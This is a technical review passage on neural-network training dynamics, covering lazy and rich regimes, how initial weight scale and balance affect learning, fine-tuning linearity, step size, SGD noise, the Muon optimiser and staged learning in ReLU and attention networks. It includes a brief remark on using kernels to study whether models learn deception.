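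In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) distinguish "upstream" initialisations, which make the earlier layers learn faster, from "downstream" ones, which make the later layers learn faster. They find that linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced weights, but that an upstream imbalance can speed up feature learning in nonlinear networks.

A single hidden unit shows how this can happen. For the linear network f(x) = a(w·x), the kernel is

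a² x·x′ + (w·x)(w·x′).

If a starts much larger than w, the vector w quickly turns towards the target direction, but the kernel hardly changes because its dominant first term does not depend on w. With a ReLU activation, that term is present only when the unit is active on both x and x′. Turning w changes which inputs activate the unit, so it can change the kernel a great deal.

Kunin and colleagues tested this by training a wide two-layer ReLU network on targets generated by a network with a few hidden units. With small initial weights and an upstream imbalance, the hidden units lined up with those of the target network, and the test loss was lowest. With a downstream imbalance, they did not line up. Upstream initialisations also reduced the data needed to learn hierarchical tasks and shortened the delay before networks generalised in modular arithmetic. Deep linear networks therefore give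 the wrong prediction about the effect of balance in nonlinear ones.

### The cost of fixed features

Linearised networks are useful as a theory because their test error can be predicted from the kernel's eigenvalues, the number of training examples and how the target function divides among the kernel's eigenfunctions. Simon and colleagues show that such predictions agree closely with experiments. No comparably general formula exists for networks that learn features.

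Those predictions hold only while the kernel stays nearly constant, and in that regime networks may need far more data. Woodworth and colleagues give a simple case in which only r of d random inputs affect the target. The sparse solution generalises well with on the order of r ln d examples, while the lazy solution needs on the order of d. For d = 1,000 and r = 5, these are about 35 and 1,000, up to constant factors. The lazy model spreads its weight over all the inputs because its kernel treats them equally and cannot adapt to the few that matter.

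However, small initial weights slow training, so Woodworth and colleagues recommend the largest initial scale at which the network still generalises. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were at the edge of the lazy regime.

Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and lazy training on CIFAR10. They trained widened versions of two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, with the normal output scale and with the output multiplied by ten million.

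| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did worse than other methods with fixed features, which had reached 82% to 84% on the same task. This is strong evidence that the ordinary networks were not lazy.

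The gap in test accuracy is weaker evidence about the best that a linearised network can do, since it partly reflects unfinished training. The linearised models had enough weights to fit every training image but fitted only about 60%, because many eigenvalues of the kernel were so small that training along the corresponding directions was extremely slow. Chizat and colleagues mention a specially designed linearised network that avoids this problem and reaches 77.4% test accuracy.

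### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a new task, usually with small changes to its weights. Chizat and colleagues' criterion suggests that fine-tuning should be lazier than training from scratch, since the pretrained model often starts with a small error. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear.

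*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes 2023 work by Malladi and colleagues, who proved that fine-tuning with a constant kernel is possible under certain conditions, including a meaningful prompt that states the new task in a form close to the pretraining task. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, however, the linear approximation did not always hold.

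Rahimi Afzal and colleagues made fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains only small low-rank additions to some of the weight matrices. The tasks were to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart.

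| Task | Penalty strength | Distance moved | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 barely reduced accuracy, so good solutions exist close to the pretrained weights. But the penalty reduced the gap much less than it reduced the distance the weights moved, and on SST-2 a weak penalty of 0.1 increased the gap to 3.40. The accuracies are for the fine-tuned model, so the linearised model might not do as well.

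The theory may be useful even if the kernel is not constant. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but that its directions change very little. If only the overall size of the kernel changes, the model's outputs follow the same path as with a constant kernel, at a different speed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar result by Ren and Sutherland, who found that the relative influence of training examples on other inputs stays roughly stable.

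Even if fine-tuning is nearly linear, the features it relies on come from pretraining, which a linearised network does not explain. The two stages also interact. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, in diagonal linear networks, the initial weights used for pretraining affect whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich, and that relative scale is crucial.

### Frequencies, values and deception

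A kernel ranks functions by how easily the network learns them. Using this ranking to predict what a trained model will do is difficult, because the functions have to be related to behaviour that people care about. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, its eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. Networks with common activations typically learn the low-frequency waves first.

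In a review of papers on inductive bias for LessWrong readers interested in AI alignment, Quintin Pope argues that this is why so much of the research is about frequency. Such functions are easy to order by how fast they oscillate, but it is very hard to say which of them would incline a network towards particular values or deception. Pope considers this difficulty the main obstacle to using the kernel in alignment research, ahead of the lack of a theory of how the kernel changes.

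Pope suggests studying the kernels of pretrained language models, because pretraining has probably reshaped them so that meaningful behaviours are easier to learn. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues have since computed such kernels for RoBERTa, using 32 training examples per task. They used the kernels to predict performance at classifying sentences and reviews, which is still far from predicting whether a model will deceive.

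## Do the results survive finite steps, noise and other optimisers?

Most of the theorems so far assume gradient flow on the full training set. In practice, training takes finite steps, usually computes each step from a random sample of the examples, and often uses an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. In linear networks, small steps barely change the results, and random sampling mainly changes the speed of learning. Large steps and noisy labels can change where training ends, and with the optimiser Muon, networks no longer learn modes in order of strength.

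### Small steps

*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves that in diagonal networks with two or more layers, discrete gradient descent ends exactly where gradient flow would have ended from slightly different initial weights.

The two-layer case shows why. Write each weight as w = u², and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w. A step of size η multiplies u by 1 − 2ηg, so ln w changes by

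2 ln(1 − 2ηg) ≈ −4ηg − 4η²g².

The first term is what gradient flow would give. The second is the effect of the finite step, and it lowers w whatever the sign of g. Its total over training is finite because g goes to zero, and this total is roughly proportional to η. If gradient flow started from a weight whose logarithm was the original initial value plus this total, it would reach the same end point as gradient descent.

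In the running example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, gradient flow from 0.0001 leaves w₁ at 0.0100, while gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 leaves it at about 0.0108. Gradient descent ends slightly further from the sparse solution (0, 1) because w₂ has the larger gradient, so finite steps lower its effective starting value more. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut point out that this effect does not directly favour sparsity, since it penalises the weights that move most.

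Earlier proofs for deep diagonal networks treated gradient descent as an approximation to gradient flow, and either needed exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors. The new bound on the shift is linear in the step size. It also holds for random batches of examples, as long as some solution fits all the data. In experiments with 100 weights, three of them nonzero, and 20 measurements, the shift grew linearly as predicted. Training also converged at larger step sizes than the proof allows.

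The result also applies to matrix problems with commuting measurements. Gunasekar and colleagues' proof for this case did not extend to finite steps, but the problem reduces to a diagonal network, so small steps shift the end point only slightly.

### Steps large enough to make the loss oscillate

Larger steps have a different effect, which the network f(x) = abx shows most simply. Take x = 1 and target s, and let r = s − ab be the error. A step adds ηbr to a and ηar to b, so it multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by

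1 − η²r².

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance exactly. Small steps nearly conserve it, because r vanishes before the factors add up to much.

The curvature of the loss at a minimum is a² + b², and gradient descent can settle there only if this is below 2/η. Suppose s = 1 and training starts at (a, b) = (3, 0.1). Gradient flow ends near (3.02, 0.33), where the curvature is 9.2. With η = 0.05, gradient descent ends at almost the same point, and the imbalance falls by about 0.2%. With η = 0.25, the limit is 8, so that minimum is unstable. The error changes sign at every step, and its size grows from 0.7 to 1.24 before it shrinks. The imbalance falls from 8.99 to 5.75, and training ends near (2.43, 0.41), where the curvature is 6.1.

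In larger networks, the curvature often rises during training to about 2/η and then stays near that value, while the loss oscillates but falls over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's theorem does not cover it.

In the example, oscillation makes the two layers more balanced, and balanced layers make a linear network less lazy. A large step size can therefore partly undo the effect of an unbalanced start. But even the balanced minimum has curvature 2s, so no minimum is stable once the step size η exceeds 1/s.

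### Random batches of examples

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* models it as gradient flow plus random noise whose size depends on the current weights. With whitened inputs and weights that stay balanced and aligned, each mode again follows its own equation. The noise adds variance to a mode of strength u at the rate

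(η/B) N² u^(4−4/N) (2(s − u)² + σ²),

where B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of any noise in the targets.

The noise scales with a power of u, so it is small while a mode is weak and does little to help a weak mode overtake a strong one. If the targets are exact, the noise also disappears as u approaches s. In a two-layer network it is greatest when the mode is half-learned. SGD therefore preserves the order of learning, and each mode ends at its correct strength, as in gradient flow. In simulations, the order also stayed the same when the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned.

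The equation predicts learning times less reliably. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the noisy flow took about 30.

Only one product matrix fits the data in this setting, so these results do not show how noise affects which solution training reaches when many fit the data. In diagonal networks, noise does affect which one it reaches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime* cites a 2021 result by Pesme and colleagues that a continuous model of SGD reaches sparser solutions than gradient flow.

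The formula for small steps suggests why. In it, each weight's squared gradients reduce that weight's effective initial size. A single example can produce a large gradient even for an input unrelated to the target, so random batches reduce the effective initial size of every weight, and smaller initial weights favour sparse solutions. With full-data gradients, the reduction is mainly in the weights relevant to the target.

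### Noisy labels

Noise in the targets does change the end point. Even when only one matrix fits the clean data, the modes keep fluctuating around their correct strengths. In a two-layer network, the variance of these fluctuations is about ησ²s/B. For a mode of strength s = 4, trained with step size η = 0.01, batch size B = 10 and noise variance σ² = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce the fluctuations.

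Label noise can also move a network from lazy to rich training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, study a wide network with one output that starts in the lazy regime. At every step they add fresh noise of +σ or −σ to the target. Let w be the input weights of one hidden unit and a its output weight. One step on an input x with error r changes ‖w‖² − a² by

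−η²r²((w·x)² − a²‖x‖²).

This is the matrix version of the shrinking imbalance in f(x) = abx. In a wide network, a starts much smaller than w, so the change is usually negative and the first layer shrinks. Without label noise, r goes to zero and the shrinking stops, but noise redrawn at every step keeps r at about σ or more, so the shrinking continues long after the network has fitted the clean targets. The hidden units then turn towards the true solution, and the network becomes sparser.

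Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given width, with high probability every hidden unit leaves the lazy regime after a number of steps proportional to 1/(η²σ²). The theorem requires very small steps, and it counts even a small movement as leaving the lazy regime. With 10,000 hidden units, a unit's weight vector starts with a length of about 1 and only has to move by more than 0.01. The theorem alone is therefore weak evidence of substantial feature learning.

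Their experiments on CIFAR10 add some support. Randomly changing 5% to 20% of the labels at each step raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a nonlinear network, by about 1.5 percentage points. The resulting networks also kept more of their accuracy after weight pruning. The comparison used SGD without momentum or weight decay, so the gain could be smaller in a standard training setup.

### Muon and the order of the modes

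Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the size of the update along each mode. If the gradient for a weight matrix, averaged over recent steps, has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, Muon updates the matrix by approximately UVᵀ, so every nonzero singular value of the update is about 1.

In the aligned two-layer network, the gradient for the first layer has singular values bᵢ(sᵢ − aᵢbᵢ). The factors sᵢ and bᵢ make gradient descent learn strong modes first, and replacing all the singular values by 1 removes both. Each layer's strength then grows at a constant rate, so from a start near zero

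u = t² until t = √s.

The mode stops growing once it reaches s. For the earlier task with modes of strength 4 and 1, this gives:

| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

With updates of fixed size, the modes grow at the same rate, so the weaker one finishes first. There is no plateau, because the updates do not shrink near a saddle. There is also no rank-one stage, so stopping early no longer gives a low-rank approximation. In Lampinen and Ganguli's noisy example, where the signal had strength 3.25 and the noise modes had strengths of up to 1.71, this method would finish fitting the noise at time 1.31 and the signal at 1.80.

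The calculation is for spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that doesn't average over steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests what harm losing the order does. One task uses a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources, each with its own layer, and a shared 64 by 64 layer between them. The same four numbers go in from every source and the same four vectors should come out, but training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of sources. SGD learned a shared layer of about rank 4 and gave the right outputs for the unseen pairs. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairs equally well, but its shared layer had a much higher effective rank and it failed on the unseen pairs.

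The full Muon optimiser showed a similar weakness in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as 2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly on −2.

Learning strong features first can help or hurt. In another experiment, each handwritten digit came with a bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit for longer than Muon did, and it did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better.

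All these tasks are small, and the experimenters designed some of them to hide part of the structure during training. The results show that the choice of optimiser can affect generalisation even when the training loss is the same. No one knows whether Muon harms generalisation in this way in large language models, although developers already use it to train some, including DeepSeek-V4.

### Is gradient descent needed at all?

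Some of the preference for simple solutions may come from the network itself rather than from the training algorithm. One way to separate the two is to draw random weights until some fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, this "guess and check" method would generalise well too, because most of the weights that fit the data also generalise. Earlier experiments with nonlinear networks gave conflicting results on whether it does.

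In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) answered that question for matrix factorisation and found that width and depth have opposite effects.

As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the training data. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum over the hidden units, so with many independent random units the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. Selecting products that match the observed entries then gives no information about the others. In the 2 by 2 completion problem with known entries 1, 2 and 2, the unknown entry would keep its original random distribution around zero.

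Gradient descent, by contrast, provably recovers low-rank matrices at any width if the network has two layers and small initial weights, and the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first proven case in which guess and check generalises worse than gradient descent. Their theorem on guess and check also covers some nonlinear activations, such as tanh. It keeps the required closeness of fit to the data fixed as the width grows, so it does not rule out better results at a given width when guesses must fit much more closely.

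Guess and check works better with more layers. A product of many random square matrices usually has one singular value much larger than the rest, so after rescaling to a fixed norm it is close to rank one. If the true matrix has rank one and the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property, a nearly rank-one guess that fits the data must be close to the true matrix. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a bad reconstruction falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of layers.

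Their experiments used 5 by 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. With two layers, the accuracy of guess and check fell to chance level as the width increased, while gradient descent reconstructed the matrix well at every width. With the width fixed at five, guess and check improved with depth, up to ten layers, and its accuracy approached that of gradient descent.

Part of the low-rank bias of deep factorisations may therefore come from the factorisation rather than from gradient descent. However, the depth theorem covers only the favourable case where the true matrix has rank one, which is the rank that deep random products tend towards.

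### How long does a network remember its initial weights?

In the linear theory, where training ends depends heavily on the scale and balance of the initial weights. This requires training to preserve some information about them. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, use the imbalance a² − b² to explain how that information is lost. Finite steps shrink the imbalance at a rate proportional to η² per step, while weight decay of strength λ shrinks it at a rate proportional to λη. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, can change it by an amount proportional to η.

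An optimiser can change the imbalance, a² − b², and still preserve some information about the starting weights. If it increases a and b by the same fixed amount at each step, as a very simple version of Adam would, a² − b² changes but a − b keeps its initial value.

Das and colleagues measured the memory in practice by training the nonlinear network ResNet-9 on CIFAR10 from initial weights of different scales. The table shows the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales, for batches of 128 images.

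| Training method | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.001, 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, step size 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Standard tuned SGD | 0.0 |

In the first row, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Fitting the training data therefore does not remove the effect of the initial scale. Training for longer with small steps does not remove it either, since the accumulated effect of finite steps, estimated as the sum of η² divided by the batch size, is still only about 0.01 after 5,000 epochs. The standard recipe, which combines large steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies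 of the images, removed the gap between scales and gave the highest test accuracy, 94.2%.

Of these methods, SGD with small steps is the closest to gradient flow, and initial scale affects it most, as the linear theory would suggest. But the mechanism in ResNet-9 need not be the same. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant hardly changes its output. Larger initial weights mainly make each step smaller relative to the weights. Das and colleagues also varied only the overall scale, so even with the recipe that showed no gap, the result could depend on other properties of the initial weights.

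## Do nonlinear networks learn in the same stages?

Many nonlinear networks also learn in stages when their initial weights are small, but the linear theory rarely predicts the timing. It predicts the timing exactly for some two-layer ReLU networks. For deep networks with smooth activations, a closely related theory predicts how the length of the first plateau depends on the initial weights and the data. For transformers, the evidence is mostly that they resemble linear networks in learning simple patterns before complicated ones, and no formula gives the times.

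### ReLU networks that follow the linear equations

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, study two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that shift the input to each hidden unit. A ReLU can be written as σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, so such a network computes

f(x) = ½ Σ aₕ(wₕ·x) + ½ Σ aₕ|wₕ·x|,

where wₕ holds the input weights of hidden unit h and aₕ is its output weight. The first sum is linear in x. The second stays the same when x changes to −x. If f is an odd function, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), the second sum must vanish. The only odd functions these networks can represent are therefore linear ones.

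Now suppose the data are symmetric: x and −x are equally common, and the target is odd. If the network currently computes a linear function, its error r(x) is odd too, so r(x)x has the same value at x and −x. Each hidden unit is active on only one input of each pair, so its average gradient is exactly half that of a linear unit with the same weights and errors.

The network also has to remain linear as it trains. From small random weights, some hidden units turn towards the direction β in which the inputs correlate with the target, and get positive output weights. The others turn towards −β and get negative ones. If the two groups have the same total strength R, the output is

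Rσ(β·x) − Rσ(−β·x) = Rβ·x,

which is linear. The network then follows the solution for a linear network at half the speed. For a mode of strength 4 that starts at 0.001, the half-learning time rises from 1.04τ to 2.07τ. Earlier simulations had found ReLU networks to be about twice as slow, and the theorem explains why. It holds for both squared and logistic loss.

This is the strongest agreement between linear and ReLU networks, but it holds because the ReLU network behaves like a linear one, so it cannot fit a target that is odd but not linear. Zhang and colleagues point out that a 2021 proof about leaky ReLU networks adds training examples that make the data symmetric, which can stop the network from learning a task it might otherwise have learned.

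Less symmetric data can produce several linear learning processes in one network. On the XOR task, where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, a two-layer ReLU network behaves like several independent linear networks. Deep ReLU networks without biases can represent some nonlinear odd functions, but when the target is linear, their weights develop a low-rank structure similar to that of deep linear networks. The evidence for this similarity is only experimental.

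Most practical networks do have biases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that biases are important for learning nonlinear tasks, but in the experiments in *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025), adding biases brought the dynamics of ReLU networks closer to those of linear models.

### Switching linear paths on and off

For a given input, a ReLU either passes a hidden unit's signal unchanged or blocks it. A ReLU network is therefore a linear network with gates that open and close depending on the input. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend the linear theory to nonlinear tasks. It groups hidden units with the same pattern of open and closed gates into a path. If the gates stay fixed during training, each path learns like a linear network that sees only the examples for which its gate is open, though all open paths share the same error.

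Their simplest task has four training points. The first two coordinates are ±1 and form an XOR problem, and the third is Δ for positive examples and −Δ for negative ones. For any Δ above 0, a linear classifier can separate the classes using the third coordinate alone.

One possible gated network has a path for the two positive examples and another for the two negative ones. In the average of label times input over the whole data set, the first two coordinates cancel on each path, leaving a vector of length Δ/2. Another gated network has a separate path for each example. Nothing cancels, but each path sees only a quarter of the data, so the length is √(2 + Δ²)/4. This length sets how fast a path grows at the start, just as the strength of a mode does in a linear network. The two are equal when

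4Δ² = 2 + Δ², or Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

Above this value the first gated network learns faster, and below it the second does. Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units at several values of Δ, and each time the loss curve closely matched the faster gated network's. A ReLU network therefore switches to a nonlinear decision boundary near Δ = 0.82, although a linear one would work for every Δ above 0.

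They then tested a task in which a network receives an item and one of three contexts and has to list the item's properties. Some properties are the same in every context, while others apply in only one. The gated network that matched the ReLU network had one path active in all three contexts and three paths that were each active in two, rather than one path per context. In versions with four and five contexts, each contextual path was active in all contexts but one. Sharing a path between contexts lets it learn from more of the data, so it learns faster.

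With one hidden layer, the predicted loss curves agreed almost perfectly with the simulations. With two hidden layers, the timing varied between runs because the layers did not always align with the modes of the data in the same way. Typical loss curves of the ReLU and gated networks were still close. In both networks, the shared path aligned around epoch 500 and the contextual paths appeared around epoch 12,000.

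These predictions are quantitative, but making them requires knowing the gates. Jarvis and colleagues chose the gates by analysing each task, and also recovered them from a trained ReLU network by clustering its hidden units. Any ReLU network has an equivalent gated network, but one with many different gating patterns is just as hard to understand as the ReLU network.

### What "simple" means in other architectures

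In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) propose that many networks learn in stages for the same reason. They treat a layer as a sum of interchangeable units. In each stage, training makes one or a few more units useful. By their definition, a function is simple if the architecture can compute it with few units.

| Architecture | Unit | Simple functions have |
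|---|---|---|
| Linear network | Hidden neuron | Low rank |
| ReLU network | Hidden neuron | Few kinks, where the slope changes |
| Convolutional network | Kernel (filter) | Few kernels |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Few heads |

Self-attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, and each head does this with its own weights.

The saddles come from the solutions of narrower networks. If we copy one unit of a narrow network at its best solution and split theunit's original output weight between the two copies, the wider network computes the same function and all its gradients are still zero. If more units would allow a better fit, this point is usually a saddle of the wider network. Units with identical weights have identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient flow. A wide network that starts with many identical units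 therefore behaves like a narrow one throughout training.

This shows that a wide network can pass through the solutions of narrower ones, but not that it will. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why it might. In a linear network, the strongest mode of the data grows fastest in all hidden units at once, so the weights become nearly rank one. In a layer whose response is quadratic in each unit's input weights, as in a simplified form of self-attention, the unit with the largest initial weights grows much faster than the others. For example, if two weights follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.9.

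The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations of linear networks and of self-attention without its usual softmax normalisation:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Modes of equal strength | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

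They also found that training can have stages without starting near a saddle. They gave linear networks large low-rank initial weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell quickly from the start, then went through plateaus as the remaining modes grew. When the initial weights had high enough rank, the loss fell exponentially even though the network learned a low-rank solution, so an exponential loss curve doesn't prove that training is lazy.

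Tanh networks are probably an exception. At first their weights become nearly rank one, as in a linear network. But once the weights are larger, hidden units with proportional input weights no longer compute proportional outputs, so the network does not generally behave like one with a single hidden unit. The match that Saxe and colleagues found between a tanh network and the linear formula may therefore not extend to other tasks.

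Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and the effectively narrow networks exist for all the architectures in the first table, including deep ones. Their analysis of the movement between saddles is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks that are linear or quadratic in each unit's input weights. They show the stages in ReLU networks using simulations. Their account explains why such different architectures have similar loss curves, but it does not give the timing of the stages for every architecture.

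### A conservation law that almost holds

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives the timing of the first stage for deep networks with smooth activations. It starts from the conservation law for neighbouring layers and calculates how much a nonlinear activation breaks that law.

With one hidden unit, f(x) = aσ(wx). Let z = wx be the input to the activation and r the target minus the output. For a single training example, gradient flow on the squared loss is

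da/dt = rσ(z),  dw/dt = raxσ′(z).

It follows that

d(w² − a²)/dt = 2ra(zσ′(z) − σ(z)).

The defect in the conservation law is zσ′(z) − σ(z). It is zero for a linear activation, where σ(z) = z and σ′(z) = 1, and for ReLU everywhere except z = 0, where the slope is undefined. For tanh it is about −⅔z³ when z is small, or about −0.0007 at z = 0.1. At z = 1 it is −0.34, so the law no longer holds even approximately.

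Rawal and DeWeese prove the corresponding identity for any two neighbouring layers, any smooth activation and any differentiable loss. They also prove a matrix version, which they need to track the directions of the weights as well as their size. While the signals in the network are small, layers that started small grow together almost as they would in a linear network.

### How long the first plateau lasts

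Suppose that the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest with weights of ordinary size. In a linear chain with one unit per layer, let w be the common value of the r small weights and k the product of the others. While the output is small,

dw/dt = kΓw^(r−1),

where Γ measures how strongly the input correlates with the target. The exponent is r − 1 because the gradient of each small weight contains all the other small weights as factors. The time for w to grow from ε to a fixed threshold of 0.1 is then as follows, in units of 1/(kΓ):

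| Small layers | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | None |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | Logarithmic |
| 3 | 90 | 990 | 1/ε |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 | 1/ε² |

For a linear network whose layers all start small, these rates agree with the escape times of Li, Luo and Lyu. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same rates hold for full nonlinear networks of finite width with one output, squared loss and activations such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. Total depth and width affect only the constant factor. A 20-layer network in which only two layers start small therefore has a delay logarithmic in 1/ε, whereas a four-layer network in which every layer starts small has a delay proportional to 1/ε².

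In the general case, Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of target times input, so it can be calculated from the training data before training starts. If the target depends on several features, their contributions add as vectors and can partly cancel. For example, if two equally strong features depend on different directions of whitened inputs, increasing the angle between those directions from 60 to 120 degrees divides Γ by 1.73 and makes the plateau 1.73 times as long.

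Rawal and DeWeese tested whether Γ predicts escape times better than simpler measures of signal strength. They fitted one constant to 17 conditions and predicted the escape time for the condition left out. The average error was 0.8% with Γ, 38% with the strength of the strongest feature, and 49% with the sum of the strengths.

They also used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 as inputs, with both artificial targets and targets based on the class labels. They fixed the constant for the artificial targets using one MNIST measurement. The theory then correctly predicted the escape times for the other targets, the other initial scales and CIFAR-10. They needed a new constant for each number of small layers. The predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and for small random batches.

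This is a quantitative prediction for deep nonlinear networks, although it gives ratios of times rather than absolute times. It applies only when Γ is not zero. In the task of Jarvis and colleagues, E[yx] is (0, 0, Δ), so Γ = Δ. At Δ = 0 the task is pure XOR, and the leading term that drives the escape disappears. If a network still escapes, it does so through a weaker effect and on a different timescale.

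### Several features leave the saddle together

Rawal and DeWeese's theory also describes what the network learns as it leaves the first saddle. Unlike deep linear networks, which learn strong modes before weak ones, nonlinear networks with one output do not learn features in order of strength during this first escape.

Suppose the inputs are again whitened and the target is the sum of two nonlinear features, with strengths 4 and 1, that depend on perpendicular directions of the input. Near the saddle, the network is almost linear and responds only to E[yx], a single vector that contains both features in the ratio 4 to 1. Once the weights have clearly outgrown their initial size, the network's correlations with the two features grow in that same ratio, so the weaker feature appears at the same time as the stronger one.

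The results differ from those of Saxe and colleagues because the number of outputs differs. With one output, the correlation between inputs and targets is a vector and has only one mode, whether the network is linear or nonlinear. Rawal and DeWeese checked the ratios in simulations with three features, including cases where the features partly cancelled. They used the growth of one feature to predict the growth of the other two, and the predicted curves closely matched the simulated ones.

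The result covers only the linear part of each feature. The network still has to learn the nonlinear parts after it leaves the saddle, and it may learn them in separate stages. The theory does not cover this later learning because the layers that started small are no longer small by then.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

Rawal and DeWeese's method approximates the activation by a straight line near zero, which doesn't work for ReLU because its slope changes there. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) instead use homogeneity, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the network's output by a power of that number. Near the origin, the change in the loss scales in the same way. When the weights are tiny, their direction can change much faster than their length, so they turn towards what Bantzis and colleagues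 call an escape direction and then grow along it.

In a deep linear network, every layer has rank one in the fastest escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues prove a weaker result for ReLU networks. When ℓ is large enough, the singular values of layer ℓ other than the largest contribute at most a constant divided by √ℓ of the sum of squared singular values. Layers closer to the output are therefore closer to rank one. The ReLUs in these layers also have less effect, because most of their inputs are already positive.

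Unlike in the linear case, the first layers can have rank above one during the fastest escape. Bantzis and colleagues place eight training points evenly around a circle, with targets that alternate between +1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank one in every layer has speed 0.41, while a direction whose first layer has rank two has speed 0.5. In experiments that followed only the direction of the weights, wider networks reached this faster escape more often.

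The bound is very weak for networks of ordinary depth. In the eight-point example, with an escape speed of 0.5, the bound falls below 100% only from about layer 115,000 onwards. The theorem establishes a trend with depth, but the evidence for low rank in practical networks comes from experiments. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST from small weights, and the loss went through two clear plateaus. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most strongly in layers four to six. A second large singular value appeared towards the end of training.

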